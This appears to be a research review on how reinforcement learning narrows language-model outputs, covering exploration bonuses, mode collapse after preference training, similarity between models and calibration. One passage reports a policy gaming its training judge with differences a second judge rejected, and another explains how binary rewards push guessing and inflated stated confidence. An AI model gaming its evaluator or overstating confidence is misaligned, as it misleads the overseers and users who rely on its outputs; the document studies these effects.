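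The distinct answers a model has found to an unsolved problem are all wrong, so losing some of them is harmful only because a narrower search may miss the right one. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and training on other problems cuts this to 0.1%. Over 400 rollouts, the chance of at least one success falls from 98% to 33%. Without a success, the problem produces no reward gradient that could reverse the decline.

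### A bonus for rarely seen answers

Even in a large sample, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, few enough for a program to count. Song and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus to the advantage of each rollout:

$$b(x,a)=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of times training has produced answer *a* to problem *x*. The bonus's weight *c* was 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. The idea comes from upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which favour the options that a learner has tried least. The bonus also rewards rare wrong answers, so a group in which every rollout fails can still change the policy. Inverse probability scaling gives wrong answers nothing because it multiplies a reward of 0. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer, since the model could otherwise collect bonuses by attaching odd answers to the same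 reasoning.

The plain bonus is always positive, so it reinforces even a wrong answer that the model has given a hundred times. Two variants subtract a baseline, either the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group or a constant $b_0$. With $b_0=0.5$, the signal $1/\sqrt{N} - 0.5$ is positive for an answer that has appeared fewer than four times, zero at four, and negative after that. A separate batch version ignores history and penalizes each rollout by the number of other rollouts in the group with the same answer, divided by the group size.

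Suppose eight rollouts are all wrong. Six give the answer 12, one gives 7 and one gives 30. Before multiplication by *c*, each rollout receives:

| Answer | Appearances so far | Plain bonus | Minus group average | Minus 0.5 | Batch penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 100 | +0.10 | −0.19 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| 7 | 4 | +0.50 | +0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.84 | +0.50 | 0 |

The group-average baseline can still favour an answer that has already appeared many times. If seven rollouts give an answer that has appeared 100 times and the eighth gives one that has appeared 25 times, the eighth gets +0.1, whereas the constant baseline would give it −0.3.

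A constant baseline also penalizes a correct answer that has appeared often. With $b_0=0.5$ and *c* = 0.2, this penalty is at most 0.1, while a correct rollout in a mixed group of eight has an advantage of at least 0.38, so training still reinforces the answer. In a group where every rollout is correct, only the penalty would remain, so Song and colleagues turn off the exploration term for those groups.

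They used $b_0=0.5$ only for the medium problems. For the easy ones they set it to 1, so the bonus gave nothing for a new answer and its only effect was to penalize every repeated answer.

Song and colleagues also prove that how much counting answers helps depends on what one attempt teaches the learner about other lines of reasoning. They study a simplified problem where *K* lines of reasoning lead to *m* answers. If trying one line of reasoning teaches the learner nothing about the others, then in the worst case it may need a number of attempts proportional to *K* to find a rewarded one. If seeing an answer once reveals every line of reasoning that leads to it, the total reward lost over *T* attempts grows no faster than $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on *K*. They acknowledge that this second assumption is very optimistic for a real language model.

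### Exploring in training and varying the output afterwards

The plain bonus helped both models solve more of their training problems, especially the medium ones. It did not reliably help on new problems. The table gives average pass@1, then pass@32, at the end of training, over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23:

| Method | Llama, easy set | Llama, medium set | Qwen, easy set | Qwen, medium set |
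| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Group-average baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

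Song and colleagues attribute the plain bonus's poor test results to a mismatch with the problem UCB was designed for. UCB suits problems like choosing between slot machines, where each machine must be tried repeatedly because the payouts are random. An answer checker gives the same mark every time, so one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Yet the plain bonus is still 0.71 for an answer's second appearance and 0.58 for its third. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers in this way harms performance on other problems. The two baseline versions have better pass@1, which fits this explanation, but no experiment tests it in isolation.

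The constant baseline raised pass@1 over GRPO in all four settings, while the batch penalty had the highest pass@32 in three of them. These are averages over three runs, and some gaps are no larger than the spread between runs. Still, there is good reason to expect the two methods to differ, because exploring over a whole run is different from varying answers within a batch. A policy can try many answers during training by giving one answer eight times in this epoch and another eight times in the next, but the finished model gives only one. A policy can also avoid the batch penalty without exploring, by giving the same eight different wrong answers in every epoch.

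In practice neither extreme occurred. Models trained with the constant baseline found more distinct answers over the course of training, and those trained with the batch penalty produced more varied groups. In a group of eight, the batch version averaged 5.39 distinct answers on unsolved problems, compared with 4.81 for GRPO. On solved problems both averaged 2.28. Token entropy followed a similar pattern. With the batch penalty it was 0.153 in wrong responses and 0.086 in correct ones, compared with 0.096 and 0.080 for GRPO. Nearly all the extra variety was therefore in wrong responses, because the method penalizes a second route to the right answer as a repeat.

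The batch penalty slowed the loss of coverage. For Llama on the medium problems, pass@32 fell from 46.9% at its best to 41.0% at the end of training, about half the drop under GRPO. Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 problems that it had already failed 512 times each. The exploration methods solved more of these problems than GRPO did, but training on them did not meaningfully improve results on the test problems with any method.

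### New strategies or new wording

Later methods work inside the response instead of counting final answers. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to protect low-probability words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, first discards as noise any token with less than 2% of the top token's probability. If the top token has 80%, the threshold is 1.6%, so "wait" at 3% survives and "cost" at 0.5% does not. When a surviving token is among the least probable in the batch and its response failed, a penalty stops the update from eliminating it.

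ProGRPO, from Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, reduces the advantage of responses in which the model is very confident. It measures confidence *c* on roughly the least certain fifth of the tokens and changes the advantage to

$$\tilde A = A + \alpha\,(c_{\mathrm{prompt}}-c_{\mathrm{response}})$$

With α = 0.3 and a prompt confidence of 0.5, two correct responses that each have an advantage of 1.73, but confidences of 0.8 and 0.3, would get adjusted advantages of 1.64 and 1.79, so training would reinforce the second, less familiar solution slightly more.

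Both research teams trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's problems and tested it on five of the same mathematics benchmarks. Across those five, Lp-Reg averaged 52.5% accuracy and its GRPO baseline 48.6%, while ProGRPO averaged 47.1% and its GRPO baseline 41.5%. Because the two baselines are seven points apart, ProGRPO's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better method. Huang and colleagues also reported each method's best score during training, which inflates all their results.

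Neither method acts on a group in which every rollout fails, because Lp-Reg requires a negative advantage and ProGRPO leaves such groups unchanged. They can help with an unsolved problem only through what the model learns from other problems. ProGRPO still improved coverage. Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@32 over six benchmarks was 68.5% with ProGRPO, compared with 54.7% with GRPO and 57.1% before training. The gain is sensitive to α, and pass@32 was only 59.8% when α was 0.7.

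It is harder to tell whether the model found new strategies. Li and colleagues report that ProGRPO's correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems overlapped much less in wording than GRPO's and were less similar in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* that such measures can confuse a change in wording with a change in strategy. They asked people whether pairs of correct solutions took the same approach, then reworded the solutions without changing the approach. On both kinds of measure, rewording alone could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches.

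A fairer measure is to count the strategies in an equal number of correct responses from each model. Lee and colleagues used a language model to group the responses by strategy, and its judgements matched human labels 85% of the time. They tested DQO, which rewards differences in meaning, and two versions of DIVER, which reward differences in text or in equations. Yeo and colleagues similarly counted strategies for their own method, which gives more credit to uncertain tokens in correct responses, and for the method in *Rebellious Student* (2026), which favours tokens where a correct response differed from its teacher's predictions.

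| Model and method | Before training | After GRPO | After the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DQO | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DIVER, text | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DIVER, equations | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DQO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DIVER, text | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DIVER, equations | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, *Rebellious Student* | 1.86 | 1.74 | 2.10 |
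| Qwen3-4B, Yeo and colleagues | 1.86 | 1.74 | 2.42 |

The Qwen2.5 rows count strategies among 16 correct responses and the Qwen3 rows among 32, so the counts are comparable only within a row. GRPO reduced the number of strategies in all three models. DQO and DIVER preserved the kind of variety they rewarded, but models trained with them always used fewer strategies than before training, and the 7-billion-parameter model used fewer than it did after GRPO. When DIVER increased textual variety, 80.6% of the increase came from solutions that shared an approach.

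These counts also show that pass@k doesn't reliably track how many strategies a model uses. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, GRPO raised pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 60.3% to 64.4% while the number of strategies fell. ProGRPO's higher pass@32 could likewise come from solving more problems in fewer ways. Huang and colleagues found that Lp-Reg keeps words like "wait" in use, but this doesn't establish that the model keeps a variety of strategies either.

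Training can also reward varied strategies directly. Lee and colleagues gave each correct rollout a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* was the number of rollouts in the group that a judge model assigned to the same approach. Song and colleagues' bonus has the same form but uses answers instead of approaches. With Lee and colleagues' bonus, the number of strategies fell to 1.43, compared with 1.79 for GRPO, according to a second judge not used in training. The training judge still counted 1.66, so the policy had learned to produce differences that only the training judge accepted.

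Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaDi-RL* that exploring token by token is the underlying mistake, because it changes wording ("therefore" to "so") much more easily than approach (algebra to geometry). They instead vary a compressed representation of the whole solution before the model writes any text. Yeo and colleagues' result counts against the strong form of this argument, since their method adjusts individual tokens and still produced the most strategies. However, that result comes from only 27 problems, all of which every tested model could solve repeatedly.

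Restricting the incentive to correct responses is another option. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add an entropy term that counts only correct responses:

$$-\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

This avoids rewarding varied mistakes, but the score depends on accuracy as well as variety. One correct response with a probability of 20% scores 0.32, while two with probabilities of 5% each score 0.30 in total. Fu and colleagues therefore checked strategies separately, using equal numbers of correct responses to MATH-500 problems, and found more strategies with their method. The method's effect on pass@32 varied between benchmarks.

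### First attempts in research work

Some current models show a similar lack of exploration outside mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For the November round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

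This evaluation does not identify the cause of these habits, because it tested finished products without comparing them to versions from before RLVR. Imitation of human text or training on human preferences could produce the same habits. Relying on a first attempt is also different from the failures Song and colleagues measured, because a model could give eight different plans to eight users and never reconsider any of them.

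## Loss of variety after training on human preferences

Developers train most chat models on human preferences as well as on checkable answers, and people were complaining that preference training makes a model's outputs too similar before RLVR existed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Evidence from RLHF applies only partly to outcome rewards, because the two kinds of reward treat equally good answers differently.

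### Scores instead of right and wrong

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, built a reward model in the usual way. They gave a language model an extra output that produces a single number, then trained it on about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which a person had marked the better one. The standard assumption behind such training, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

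$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If 60% of readers prefer the first of two stories, their reward scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds between the stories by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes the multiplier $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. If the stories were equally likely before training, the first would become about 3,300 times as likely as the second, even though 40% of readers prefer the second. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem get the same reward from a checker, so the odds between them would not change.

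The difference also affects when training stops. Suppose GRPO draws eight good stories and the reward model scores them from 2.01 to 2.08 in steps of 0.01. Dividing by the small standard deviation produces full-sized advantages, from −1.53 to +1.53, so the update favours the top story as strongly as if the others were plainly worse. Eight correct answers to a mathematics problem all have advantages of zero because they receive the same reward.

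Reward models also make mistakes. The one that Kirk and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on 75.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of pairs of news summaries. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of six leading reward models with average human ratings of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, using 25 ratings per response. The correlation dropped among responses that people had rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any noisy score correlates less well with human ratings when the responses differ little in quality. Still, the result suggests that a reward model's ranking of good answers depends little on people's average opinion of them.

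### A forum post and its correction

The term "mode collapse" became common in discussions of language models after Conjecture's forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022). The post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 put far more of its probability on a few outputs than the original GPT-3 did. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but the author removed that phrase after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model.

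According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different, supervised method, in which the model learned to imitate samples that people had rated highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. In some cases the RLHF models had higher entropy than the base models. These were early experiments, but they made it hard to treat the original observations as evidence about reinforcement learning.

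### Supervised tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They first trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, then made two others from this supervised model. They trained one using RLHF, with a KL penalty towards the supervised model. The other, best-of-16, involved no further training. It drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. For a second task, following instructions, they used models that another group had already trained in a similar way.

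GPT-4 judged the quality of the outputs. On summaries, best-of-16 did best, RLHF came second and the supervised model came last. The order was the same for Reddit posts and for news articles, which none of the models had trained on. On instructions, RLHF beat best-of-16, most clearly on requests with several steps, the test least like the training data.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after supervised tuning, both in word sequences and in meaning. The researchers measured similarity in meaning with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

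Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how much these differed from one another. The RLHF summaries were again less varied, but only slightly. Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more so, and the researchers conclude that using a reward model can't by itself explain the loss across posts. This is a weak control, though, because best-of-16 can raise a summary's probability at most 16-fold over the supervised model, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. RLHF may have lost more variety because it optimized the same reward harder.

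Two further results limit the conclusions one can draw from the study. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety in a preliminary look at the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts. The main finding therefore comes from summarization, which leaves less room for variety than story writing. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Unexpectedly, variety among summaries of the same post fell further. Yue and colleagues saw a similar drop in pass@128 with a KL penalty in RLVR.

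### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare responses, the reward model learns to do it too. Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability of a response under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

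$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term as well, which is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels.) Substituting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

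because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the power α/β. Between two responses of equal quality the last factor cancels, and the old ratio of their probabilities is raised to the power 1 + α/β. For a ratio that starts at 9:1:

| α/β | Exponent | Ratio after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 9 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27 : 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 81 : 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,561 : 1 |

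The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that training builds it into the model. Responses that were equally likely stay equally likely.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating. The response that was more typical under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Raising a response's typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of winning the comparison by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of the four contains GPT-4's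 preferences rather than people's, and another mixes the two.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is much less certain. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/200, or 0.00285, on the total. With β = 0.05, the exponent is then 1.06, and a 9:1 ratio becomes about 10:1. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give roughly 680 billion to 1. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the corrected ratio would be about 4,700:1. The measured bias could therefore be a minor influence or a decisive one, depending on β, which varies from run to run.

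It is also debatable whether raters' preference for typical text is a bias. They may prefer it partly because it is clearer or better organized in ways that a correctness rating misses.

### Asking for several answers at once

A collapsed model gives nearly the same joke each time someone asks for one. Zhang and colleagues reason that if someone instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, even the model's most likely reply has to contain five jokes. They call this prompt Verbalized Sampling. In theory, the stated probabilities could also reproduce the base model's distribution. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its average stated probability for each state came close to how often that state appears in a large collection of web text.

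They tested Verbalized Sampling at successive training stages of the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family. The models continued poems, and variety was measured as the average distance in meaning between continuations. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised tuning and to 10.8% after training on preference pairs, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's score. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but has the same KL-penalized optimum.

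Human raters saw an improvement too. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of outputs these average ratings:

| | Ordinary prompt | Asking for a list | Verbalized Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while adding probabilities produced nearly all the gain for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list requests with and without probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. In requests for up to 100 answers, mentioning probabilities changed the share of valid answers found by between −5.7 and +6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the instruction's position in the prompt. Asking outright for all the answers did about as well.

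Both techniques show that models can still produce much of the variety after training. They don't undo the collapse for someone who asks for one story, and a model that writes five stories in one reply can make the fifth different because the first four are already in its context. Zhang and colleagues also found that the plain version of their prompt lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models.

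### The same answer from different models

Jiang and colleagues tested whether switching to a different model would give more varied responses. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100, and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. When responses to the same request came from one model, their average similarity in meaning exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases (1 would mean identical embeddings). When they came from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a self-help page.

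In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) closely re-examined the study. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the measurement was replicated on newer models. They dispute what it means because Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity between responses to *different* requests, which is around 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a vocabulary.

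A fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues argue, is between responses to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each response's main idea:

| Pairs of responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
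| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by label | 54% | 20% |

(The first row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety.) A similarity above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two responses share an idea. Some convergence remains after correcting for this, since all pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

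Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Jiang and colleagues described metaphors about time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of their own 750 responses. In responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% involved weaving. By this count, the models appear more concentrated on a single idea, with many other ideas that each occur rarely. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

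Nobody knows how often people would choose the river metaphor, which is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small group of crowd workers, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human baseline, the similarity between models' answers can't show that those answers are narrower than the human writing they might replace.

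The convergence may extend to research ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), 12 frontier models from four companies read papers and proposed new hypotheses to extend them. Hypotheses from different models remained highly similar, and asking several models added only limited variety over asking one repeatedly. The test used the same kind of embedding comparison, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies here. It may apply more strongly because every model received the full text of the same paper.

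### Supervised tuning, chat templates and shared data

Jiang and colleagues studied finished models and leave the cause of the similarity open. Judging by the Tulu figures, supervised tuning is the largest single source of lost variety. Of the 34.6 points the model lost under an ordinary prompt, it lost 24.6 before training on any preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues found that imitation accounted for an even larger share of the loss in Olmo 3 Think. A typicality bias among raters can't explain losses at a stage that doesn't use their comparisons. It could still explain the last ten points in Tulu, which were about half of the variety left after supervised tuning.

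*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety after supervised tuning to the tuning examples, which are much less varied than the text a base model learned from. A model that imitates them well becomes less varied too. The paper finds that the problem gets worse in larger models. In the instruction-following models that Kirk and colleagues tested, all the tuning examples came from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. If many developers tuned on the output of the same few systems, different models would give similar answers, in addition to each model's own answers becoming less varied.

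How much of the loss is attributed to each training stage also depends on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through a controlled training process and found that supervised and reward-based tuning had different effects on the spread of token probabilities and on the variety of complete outputs. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became more uniform even when training included methods to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged the success of those methods by wording and embeddings.

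Part of the loss may depend on the prompt's format. Chat models receive each request inside a template with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers restrict what a model writes in open-ended tasks, even at a high sampling temperature. This complicates comparisons with base models, which usually get no template. But the template is hardly a cause separate from tuning, because the markers have no such effect until tuning has paired them with a certain kind of answer.

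Shared pretraining data and a preference for typical text can also combine to make different models' outputs more alike. Suppose two base models trained on similar web text both produce the river metaphor nine times as often as the thief metaphor. They use the same metaphor 82% of the time. If preference training squares that ratio in each model, to 81 to 1, they match 97.6% of the time, even though neither learned from the other.

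### Which parts apply to outcome rewards

RLVR lacks this account's typicality term. A checker's reward doesn't depend on how familiar a correct response is, so α is zero. RLVR also has no equivalent of the 60:40 split between readers. Any extra reward for format or length is an exception, because it separates correct answers by style and can then act much like a preference.

Other parts are common to both. Frequent sampling gives common responses an advantage, and each update affects other prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task showed that a policy can settle on one answer even when another earns the same reward, so collapse doesn't require raters who prefer familiar responses. The same process could account for some of the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured under RLHF. One way to find out how much would be to round a reward model's scores so that responses of nearly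 equal quality tie.

When training on human preferences makes a model's stories less varied, most of what disappears was acceptable, because a request for a story has no wrong answers to eliminate. In mathematics, much of the variety that RLVR removes consists of mistakes. RLVR trains models on problems with checkable answers, so it can make stories more alike only by changing parameters that the model also uses to write stories.

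## Whether trained models become overconfident

A model that gives the same answer in all 16 samples looks certain, whether or not the answer is right. When training makes a model's answers less varied, it can therefore mislead anyone who uses the model's consistency, or its stated confidence, to decide which answers to check. Results differ on whether RLVR makes calibration worse, largely because studies measure confidence differently and test models on different problems.

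### Measuring confidence and calibration

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three measures of confidence: token probability, stated confidence (a figure in the model's output) and agreement among samples. Narrowing raises agreement almost by definition, and can do so even when the model is wrong. For example, Song and colleagues found that RLVR reduced the number of distinct answers even on problems the model had not solved. Most calibration experiments use token probability or stated confidence rather than agreement.

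For *N* answers with confidence $q_i$ and correctness $a_i$ (1 or 0), the Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and three in each group are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.285.

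A model can get an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At an AUROC of 0.5, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show how much measures of confidence can differ. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several paragraphs. After training, the AUROC was 0.50 for the model's stated confidence and 0.72 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Token probability still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was much too high, with an ECE of 0.36. The model usually commits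 to an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens are very probable by the time it writes them.

### Why a 1-or-0 reward encourages guessing

When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 20% chance of getting a question right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know." Guessing is therefore better whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of RLVR. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 5% or 100% confident.

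A reward based only on the final answer gives a model no reason to state doubt and no direct reason to exaggerate its confidence. GRPO can still encourage exaggeration indirectly if the model writes a confidence figure during training, because the figure receives the same advantage as the rest of its rollout. Suppose half the rollouts state 95% and are right 60% of the time, while the others state 70% and are right 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so before scaling, the advantage averages +0.1 for rollouts with "95%" and −0.1 for those with "70%". Training then makes the higher figure more common, even though the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

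### Confidence before and after training

The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, the probability the model gave an option closely matched how often that option was right, but afterward the match was much worse. The post-training included RLHF and other methods, so the plots cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone RLVR. They also measure only token probability. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

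In a study of RLVR, Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, made both changes larger, and positive bonuses made them smaller. Because the researchers changed entropy deliberately, these results are better evidence of a causal link between entropy collapse and the two changes than a correlation would be. However, the researchers did not compare the probabilities with accuracy, so the experiment doesn't measure how overconfident the model became.

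Ma and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long "thinking" mode off, for about 120 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They report ECE and also what they call positive calibration error, which keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
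| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, based on a rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. This is the only one of the four error measurements that got worse, and it is hard to interpret. As they define it, positive calibration error leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it can never be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They must have calculated it some other way. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm because it appears in both measures of confidence and does not depend on the bins.

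Several other experiments compared stated confidence before and after RLVR. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and, separately, on code. The table shows ECE on problems similar to those used in training and on other kinds.

| Study | Model and training problems | Similar problems | Other problems |
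| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| | Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
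| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.34 |

On similar problems, ECE fell in eight of the nine cases. On other problems it rose in six, though sometimes by only 0.01.

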